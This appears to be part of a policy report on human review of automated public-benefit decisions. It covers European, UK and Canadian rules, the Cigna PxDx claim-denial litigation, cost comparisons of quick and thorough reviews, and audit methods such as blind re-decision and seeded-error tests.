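Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces Europe's limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978 that restricted them in court. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the "based solely" wording that many drafters borrow. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, regulators tried to stop organizations from avoiding the rule by adding a token reviewer. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making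 and Profiling*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

Under the guidelines, an organization whose staff rubber-stamp the computer's results has fabricated human involvement and is still subject to Article 22, according to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech Policy Press therefore overstates a little when it complains that there is no guidance on judging the quality of a review. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, added more detail in its draft guidance, which warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which facts matter. The draft also had separate headings for the order of data, routine and workload. The authority published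 its final guidance on July 23, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

A 2023 ruling by the European Union's highest court matters for agencies that buy fraud scores from a vendor. In a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. By analogy, Luis's fraud score could count as the decision if caseworkers almost always follow it, no matter who signs the notice.

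European regulators can also impose large fines, while Montana and New Hampshire set no penalty for skipping a review. In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority held that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

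The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Organizations there may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits when a decision uses health data or other sensitive information. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires them to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. All of this can happen after the decision. Data protection law therefore lets a British benefits office that doesn't use sensitive data choose between a meaningful review before a cut and a right to ask for one later.

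The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, lists the requirements for a meaningful review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should step in while the outcome can still change, have the ability, discretion and authority to change it, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. She must do this for every person affected, so spot checks don't count. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful review either.

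In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score, so only the successful candidate gets a meaningful review. A benefits agency would make the same mistake, with worse consequences, if its staff read approvals carefully but confirmed case closures with a click.

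The British rules might not cover software like the program that closed Dana's case. Under the ICO draft, a system does not make a decision when it applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A benefits office could argue that comparing an income with a limit is no different. The better view is that the software also evaluated Dana's personal information when it picked the old wages over her current pay stubs. But the draft's benefits example involves profiling, so it doesn't settle the question.

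The draft could still change. The consultation closed on May 29, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In Canada, whether a person must be involved in a decision depends on how much harm it could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts federal systems into four impact levels. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points where people can intervene, and a person must make the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends partly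 on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. These criteria could cause the same dispute as New Hampshire's law, because a department could rate a benefit cut as brief and reversible and leave it to software.

The directive has two advantages over the White House memoranda. It covers rules-based systems, and it still applies when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid testing and monitoring a tool by adding a reviewer. But the directive doesn't specify what the officer must examine. The government proposed changes to the text in November 2024, so anyone borrowing from it should check the current version.

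| What the reviewer needs | European guidelines | UK draft guidance | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Documentation from Level II and courses from Level III |
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Discretion and power to alter the decision | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
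| Information | All relevant data, including what the person adds | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Not specified |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but the review must come before the decision applies | No minimum |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

New York's repealed definition covered competence and authority but also left out the items in the last two rows. A legislature could add both by requiring agencies to give reviewers enough time to examine the evidence and barring agencies from marking reviewers down in evaluations for stopping cuts.

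### A record that a hearing officer can check

The ICO draft tells organizations to record how a person took part in each decision but doesn't specify what to write down. A hearing officer who opens the file months later should be able to follow the decision without calling the caseworker. The entries in the table come from a review that would have saved Dana's benefit.

| Entry | Dana's case | What a hearing officer can check |
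|---|---|---|
| Flag | September 14, wage match, warehouse, April to June, $9,600, with the software version | Whether the record describes the right person and period |
| Evidence | Wage report, July application, current pay stubs and a mail search, with the time of each | Whether the caseworker looked beyond the flag |
| First view | $1,100 a month | Whether the caseworker changed her mind after seeing the system's result |
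| System's recommendation | $3,200 a month, close the case | How the software got from the wage report to this result |
| Contacts | Letter on September 15, call on September 17, Dana says she left on June 30 | Whether the agency used her current details and gave her time to answer |
| Rule and calculation | Income limit for a family of three, with the arithmetic | Whether the result follows from the facts |
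| Reasons | The warehouse wages ended before she applied | Whether the reasons rest on evidence in the file |
| Decision | Stopped on September 17 at 2:40 p.m., with the caseworker's name and job title | Whether someone with authority acted before the notice went out |
| Correction | Warehouse job marked as ended | Whether the same record can trigger another flag |

Dana kept her benefit, so no one would appeal this decision, but the agency should still keep the record. Michigan rechecked only the flags its investigators had confirmed, so no one can tell how many errors the investigators caught. If the caseworker had released the notice, Dana should have received a copy of the record in time to prepare for her hearing.

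A vendor may refuse to explain how its software calculated the $3,200. According to Rijo, the European Union's highest court ruled in February 2025, after a similar refusal, that an organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must take any trade secret claim to a regulator or court instead of using it to refuse an answer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat directive requires Canadian departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary software for audits, investigations and court cases. An American agency could write that right into its contract.

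A detailed record can also cause harm. It may contain the new address of someone hiding from an abusive partner, so the agency has to limit who can see it. Managers may be tempted to use the time stamps to rank caseworkers by speed, which would punish the ones who make phone calls.

### The cost of a quick review and a thorough one

All the figures in this example are invented. Software flags 20,000 terminations a month, and 2,000 of them are wrong. Each worker has 130 hours a month for reviews and costs $45 an hour. A three-minute review catches 20 percent of the wrongful terminations, and a 30-minute review catches 80 percent.

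| Each month | 3 minutes per case | 30 minutes per case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Workers | About 8 | About 77 | About 69 |
| Staff cost | $45,000 | $450,000 | $405,000 |
| Wrongful cuts stopped | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful cuts that go ahead | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 fewer |
| Staff cost per wrongful cut stopped | About $113 | About $281 | About $338 for each additional one |

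An agency that already does quick reviews can use the last column to decide whether the extra 27 minutes are worth paying for. Those minutes cost about $338 for each additional family that keeps its benefit.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed catch rates. If the thorough review caught only 40 percent of the wrongful cuts, it would stop 400 more than the quick review, at a cost of about $1,013 for each additional cut stopped.

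A review also costs money when people who no longer qualify continue to receive benefits. Assume the average benefit is $300 a month. The quick review finishes before the next payment, but the letters and phone calls in the thorough review delay 5 percent of the 18,000 correct cuts past the payment date, which results in 900 extra payments, or $270,000. Assume also that each type of review wrongly stops 1 percent of the correct cuts, and that those 180 households receive three more payments before the agency finds the mistake. That adds $162,000 to the cost of either review.

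With these costs included, the quick review costs about $518 per wrongful cut stopped and the thorough one about $551. Each additional wrongful cut that the thorough review stops costs about $563. A family that loses $300 a month and waits three months to get it back goes without $900. On these assumptions, the thorough review is worth the money, even without counting missed rent or the staff time needed to reopen a case.

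State budget officials may still prefer the quicker review, because in SNAP the state now pays three-quarters of the staff cost, while the family bears most of the loss when its case is wrongly closed.

Hiring too few reviewers can cost more than hiring enough. With 60 workers instead of 77, the agency could finish 15,600 thorough reviews a month, leaving 4,400 cases unfinished. About 3,960 of those would be correct cuts, and one extra payment to each household would cost almost $1.2 million. Employing the other 17 workers would have cost about $99,000. The backlog will also put pressure on the director to send notices without a review, so the legislature should settle the staffing before the mandate takes effect.

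### Better matching before the review

The agency can also reduce wrong flags before staff see them. Suppose it stops flagging cases whose wage reports are older than the household's current pay stubs, and this removes 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong flags, including Dana's. The remaining 18,800 flags include 800 wrong ones. If the catch rates stay the same, the agency has six options.

| Setup | Monthly staff cost | Wrongful cuts that go ahead |
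|---|---|---|
| Old match, no review | $0 | 2,000 |
| Old match, 3 minutes | $45,000 | 1,600 |
| Old match, 30 minutes | $450,000 | 400 |
| Better match, no review | $0 | 800 |
| Better match, 3 minutes | $42,300 | 640 |
| Better match, 30 minutes | $423,000 | 160 |

Even with no reviewers, the better match lets through half as many wrongful cuts as the old match does with a quick review. The table leaves out the cost of reprogramming the match, but the agency pays most of that only once. A thorough review still prevents most of the remaining harm, because comparing dates can't catch some errors, such as an employer's misreported wages.

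The staff cost for each wrongful cut that the thorough review stops rises from about $281 to about $661, because reviewers have fewer errors to find. But 240 more families a month would keep their benefits, so an agency that judged the program by this cost alone would wrongly conclude that the better match had made things worse.

The better match could also have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Only about 4 percent of the remaining flags are wrong, so caseworkers may stop expecting errors and miss more of them. The new filter might also remove correct flags, such as those for people who do hold both jobs. If it dropped 800 of these, the agency would pay $240,000 a month in benefits to households that don't qualify until another check found them.

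If the agency can't change the match, it can spend more time on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,500 of the original 2,000 wrong flags are among 5,000 cases with old wage reports. Spending 30 minutes on each of those cases and three minutes on each of the other 15,000 would take 3,250 hours, or 25 workers. They would stop 1,300 wrongful cuts for about $146,000, or $113 each. The agency would prevent about four-fifths as many wrongful cuts as it would by reviewing every case thoroughly, for about a third of the staff cost.

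This approach leaves the other 15,000 households with a weak review, and 400 of the 500 wrongful cuts among them would go ahead. Under the ICO criteria, a caseworker would still have to use those three minutes to look at the evidence in each file.

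## Testing whether the review is real

An agency that gives caseworkers 30 minutes per file allows enough time for a careful review, but it still has to check that they are doing one. An auditor or court monitor can use six measures. Override rates, time logs, repeated wording and appeal results come from records that most agencies already have, and they mainly show where to investigate further. Blind re-decision and seeded-error tests take staff time, but only they estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

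### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 flags recommending a benefit cut, 800 of which are wrong, and each office overrides 800 flags. In one office, reviewers read the files carefully. In the other, reviewers have heard that management expects an override rate of about 8 percent, so they pick cases to override at random.

| Result | Careful office | Random office |
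|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| Wrongful cuts stopped | 720 | 64 |
| Correct cuts stopped by mistake | 80 | 736 |
| Wrongful cuts that go ahead | 80 | 736 |
| Catch rate | 90 percent | 8 percent |

A director who saw only the override rates would think the offices were equally good.

A very low override rate can show that a review is bad, because reviewers can't stop more wrongful cuts than they override, but no override rate can prove that a review is good.

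An agency can also raise its override rate without helping anyone. It can set a quota, count a $2 correction as an override, or count the same old wage record each time it triggers a new flag. An auditor should ask how the agency defines an override and should count households instead of flags. A falling rate may be a good sign, since better matching leaves reviewers fewer errors to find.

### What time logs revealed at Cigna

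The best-known example of what time records can show comes from private insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, at the health insurer Cigna. The system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

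At that speed, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours. Even a three-minute review of each claim would have taken 15,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

Cigna disputes this account and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* said the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool for paying doctors faster. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing signed by lawyers for both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information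 before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

It would be hard to review all of that in 1.2 seconds, so either the figure is wrong or the doctors did some of the work before the clock started. An auditor should find out what starts and stops the clock before relying on any time log.

The speed of the reviews also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But he said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

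A very low average review time is easy to notice, but the average can look reasonable even when a caseworker barely reviews most cases. If she approves 90 cuts in five seconds each and spends an hour on each of 10 others, her average is about six minutes. An auditor therefore needs the time for every case. Even those times can overstate the review, because caseworkers can leave a file open while they answer email, and an agency can program the screen to wait three minutes before it accepts a decision. A log that also records which documents the caseworker opened and whom she called is harder to fake.

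### What the court has decided so far

Several Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

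The plaintiffs alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also found that doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per request, as alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

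He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their other two claims because they had no evidence that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter and that these three had no such letters, and they had nothing to contradict her. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, lost two claims because he sued too late. Rentsch said he had learned about PxDx from the 2023 article, but a denial letter from 2016 had mentioned it.

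Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On October 30, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the schedule both sides proposed, written arguments on that request will continue until March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

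Drozd's ruling concerns private plans and a California insurance law, so it doesn't bind a benefits agency. A lawyer could still use its reasoning by analogy when a rule requires a particular person to decide, as SNAP's merit personnel rule does.

### Repeated wording and reversals on appeal

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. The vague wording of the denial letter made him suspect that the medical director who signed it had not looked closely at his case. She had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

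An auditor can look for the same problem across thousands of files by removing the names, dates and dollar amounts from the written reasons and counting how many are identical. If the same sentence is given as the reason for 400 of 500 closures, caseworkers may be pasting it. But one sentence may be right for everyone who reports moving to another state, so the auditor should open a few dozen of the files and look for a document that supports each reason. If a generative tool drafted the reasons, varied wording is weak evidence that caseworkers reviewed the files.

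Appeals undercount errors because many people who wrongly lose benefits never appeal. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. About 80 percent of the denials that Cigna customers appealed were reversed, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), an account of the lawsuit. If both figures held for PxDx, appeals would reverse 4 percent of its denials and would not show how many of the 95 percent that went unappealed were also wrong. But the 5 percent was a forecast, and the 80 percent may include other kinds of denials.

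Reversals are more useful for finding faulty policies or software than for counting errors.

An appeal inside the same organization can repeat the original mistake. Another Cigna doctor upheld van Terheyden's denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor ruled in his favor seven months after the test. An agency can also keep its reversal rate low by giving in on strong cases before the hearing, so the auditor should count those cases too.

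### Blind re-decision by a second worker

In a blind re-decision, a second caseworker decides a case again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first worker's decision. The auditor should choose the cases at random and include both cuts that reviewers stopped and cuts they released.

Suppose the auditor takes 300 released cuts and 300 stopped cuts from the random office. The second worker would find that about 24 in each sample, or 8 percent, were wrongful. At that rate, about 736 of all 9,200 released cuts and 64 of all 800 stopped cuts would be wrongful. The office therefore caught 64 of the 800 wrongful cuts (736 + 64), or 8 percent.

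The careful office needs a larger sample because so few errors get past its review. If the second worker found three wrongful cuts among 300 that were released, the office could be catching anywhere from about 73 to 96 percent of wrongful cuts.

Two workers can also agree and both be wrong if they follow the same faulty policy or if Denise's renewal form is still in an unopened envelope. The second worker should therefore search the mail and contact the household in at least some cases.

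When the two workers disagree, a more experienced person should settle the case, because either could be wrong. The auditor should also check that the test was blind. The first worker's notes or a copy of the notice may still be in the file, and a manager who wants a good result may assign the rechecks to the first worker's friends.

### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly by placing cases the auditor knows are wrong in the review queue and counting how many of them the reviewers stop. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test as one option in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance. In this test, called "mystery shopping", an organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that its reviewers' input is meaningful.

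Suppose an auditor plants 60 errors and reviewers catch 45. The measured catch rate is 75 percent, but luck affects which errors they notice. The 95 percent interval, the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 63 to 84 percent. The table shows how the range narrows as the auditor plants more errors.

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95 percent interval |
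|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75 percent | 53 to 89 percent |
| 60 | 45 | 75 percent | 63 to 84 percent |
| 240 | 180 | 75 percent | 69 to 80 percent |

Sixty planted errors are enough to tell a careful office from one that overrides at random, but detecting a decline takes more. The auditor needs about 150 planted errors in each of two tests to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from 75 to 60 percent.

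The average can hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. The 45 errors that reviewers caught might include 19 of 20 old wage records, 18 of 20 mistaken identities and only 8 of 20 miscoded rules. More training might help reviewers catch miscoded rules, but testing the software would probably help more.

**Protecting real households.** The test team should add errors only to invented cases, or to copies of old cases with every identifying detail changed. If an auditor put an error in a real family's file and a safeguard failed, the family could lose its groceries. Dana's case, in which the data match shows old warehouse wages but the file has current pay stubs, would make a good model. Two experts should agree on the right answer before the case enters the queue.

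The team also has to make sure that no button the reviewer presses can send a notice, change a payment or report the invented household to another agency, and it should test this before the review begins. Someone on the team must answer calls and emails to the contacts in the file, so that a reviewer who gets in touch hears what a real household would have told her. Afterward, the agency must remove the invented cases from its caseload statistics.

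A reviewer who stops every cut will catch all 60 errors, so the auditor should also plant 60 correct cuts. If reviewers stop 45 of those, they are stopping three cuts out of four whatever the evidence shows. If they stop only 3 of the 60, they can tell correct cuts from wrong ones. At 30 minutes each, the 120 cases take 60 hours of staff time, which would cost $2,700 at $45 an hour.

An agency can make its review look better than it is by planting obvious errors, such as an applicant who is 140 years old, or by running the test in a quiet week with its best staff. Reviewers may also recognize the planted cases and warn each other if none of the households has a history with the agency. The auditor should hold the list of planted cases, base them on real errors from past appeals, and spread them over several months.

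Staff should know that tests take place, but managers shouldn't use the results to rank individuals. If eight reviewers share 60 planted errors, each gets seven or eight, and luck will account for much of the difference between their scores.

Ben Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works, and they can do this with a seeded-error test. It covers only the kinds of errors the test team thought of, so an auditor should also use blind re-decision to look for others.

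### What a claimant's lawyer should request

A lawyer should first find out which software handled her client's case. Three of the Cigna plaintiffs lost claims because they could not show this. She should also read all of the client's old notices, because a letter that names the tool may start a legal deadline running, as it did for Rentsch.

| Request | What it may show |
|---|---|
| Every notice, and the name and version of any software that handled the case | Whether software was involved, and when the client could have known |
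| The case record, with a log of who opened which documents and when | Whether anyone looked at the evidence before the notice went out |
| The reviewer's other decisions that day, without names | Whether she approved cuts in batches |
| Written reasons in similar cases, without names | Whether staff pasted the same text |
| The reviewer's training and her permissions in the system | Whether she could recognize an error and stop the cut |
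| Staff targets, scorecards and instructions | Whether managers rewarded speed or discouraged overrides |
| Override counts, audits and seeded-error results | What the agency knew about the quality of its reviews |
| The vendor's contract, and any forecasts of savings or appeals | What the agency expected the software to do |

She can usually request her client's case records through the appeal. Records about other cases may require a public records request or a lawsuit. She should also ask the agency in writing to preserve its logs, which it may otherwise delete on a schedule.

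Forecasts can be especially useful evidence of whether a review is real. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained, Cigna expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience". A benefits agency's purchasing documents might contain a similar estimate of how many households would lose benefits under a new tool.

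The clearest evidence that no real review took place is a notice that went out before anyone opened the file. It is almost as clear that the review was not real if the reviewer could not see the evidence or stop the cut. A log showing that the reviewer approved 50 cuts in one minute without opening any documents would also be strong evidence. The agency may still say that a person decided, as a Michigan witness did about fraud findings that the system had labeled automatic. A lawyer can test such a claim by asking the reviewer which document persuaded her.

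*Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions, calls for human review to be timely. If a rule requires review before a cut, a review the week after the cut doesn't comply, however thorough it is.

A short review, a stock sentence or a low override rate is weaker evidence by itself. Two minutes may be enough if the household has written to say it moved to another state. The lawyer's case is much stronger if the same reviewer spent ten seconds on the file, opened nothing and pasted her reasons.

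Proving that no one reviewed the case doesn't prove that the client qualifies. The Cigna plaintiffs kept some of their claims about the review process but lost their claim for the benefits. A lawyer for someone like Dana should therefore bring the current pay stubs to the hearing along with the evidence about the reviewer.

### After a failed test

An agency should set the pass mark before the test, because afterward it will be tempted to choose one it has already met. It also has to decide how to account for chance. If the pass mark is 80 percent, catching 45 of 60 errors is too low, but the true catch rate could still be above 80 percent. A stricter rule would require the bottom of the 95 percent interval to reach a set level. If that level were 70 percent, reviewers would have to catch 49 of the 60 errors. Under this rule the agency has to prove that the review works, which is fair because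 households bear most of the harm if it doesn't.

If the random office fails its test, it should immediately hold every notice that relies on the same kind of flag and keep paying those households. It can still approve applications and close cases at a household's request. USDA's 2024 framework gave similar advice for AI.

The office then has to recheck the 9,200 cuts it released. New reviewers should do this without seeing the old decisions, starting with households that still have no benefits. At 30 minutes per case, the work would take 4,600 hours, or about 35 workers for a month. If only one reviewer failed, the agency may need to recheck only her cases, and the ICO recommends having a process for that situation. If most reviewers missed the same kind of error, the agency should recheck everyone's cases.

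A failed test doesn't show when reviewers began missing errors, so the agency should recheck decisions going back at least to the last test its reviewers passed. If they never passed one, it should go back to the day it started using the software.

The agency could instead restore everyone's benefits first and check the cases afterward. In this example, only 736 of the 9,200 cuts were wrong, so the agency would pay 8,464 households that don't qualify. At $300 each, that would cost about $2.5 million a month. Acting before checking makes more sense when most of the decisions are wrong, as with the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone. The state could have spared many people years of hardship by suspending all those penalties at the start.

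For each wrongful cut, the agency should restart the benefit, pay what the household missed as far back as program rules allow, cancel any resulting debt or penalty, and refund anything it has collected. It should do this without waiting for an application, because people who never appealed may not know the cut was wrong. Some of them lost their benefits because letters went to an old address, so the agency should also try phone, text and email.

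The agency should lift its hold on notices only after it has fixed the cause and reviewers have passed a new test. That test needs different planted cases, because reviewers may remember the old ones.
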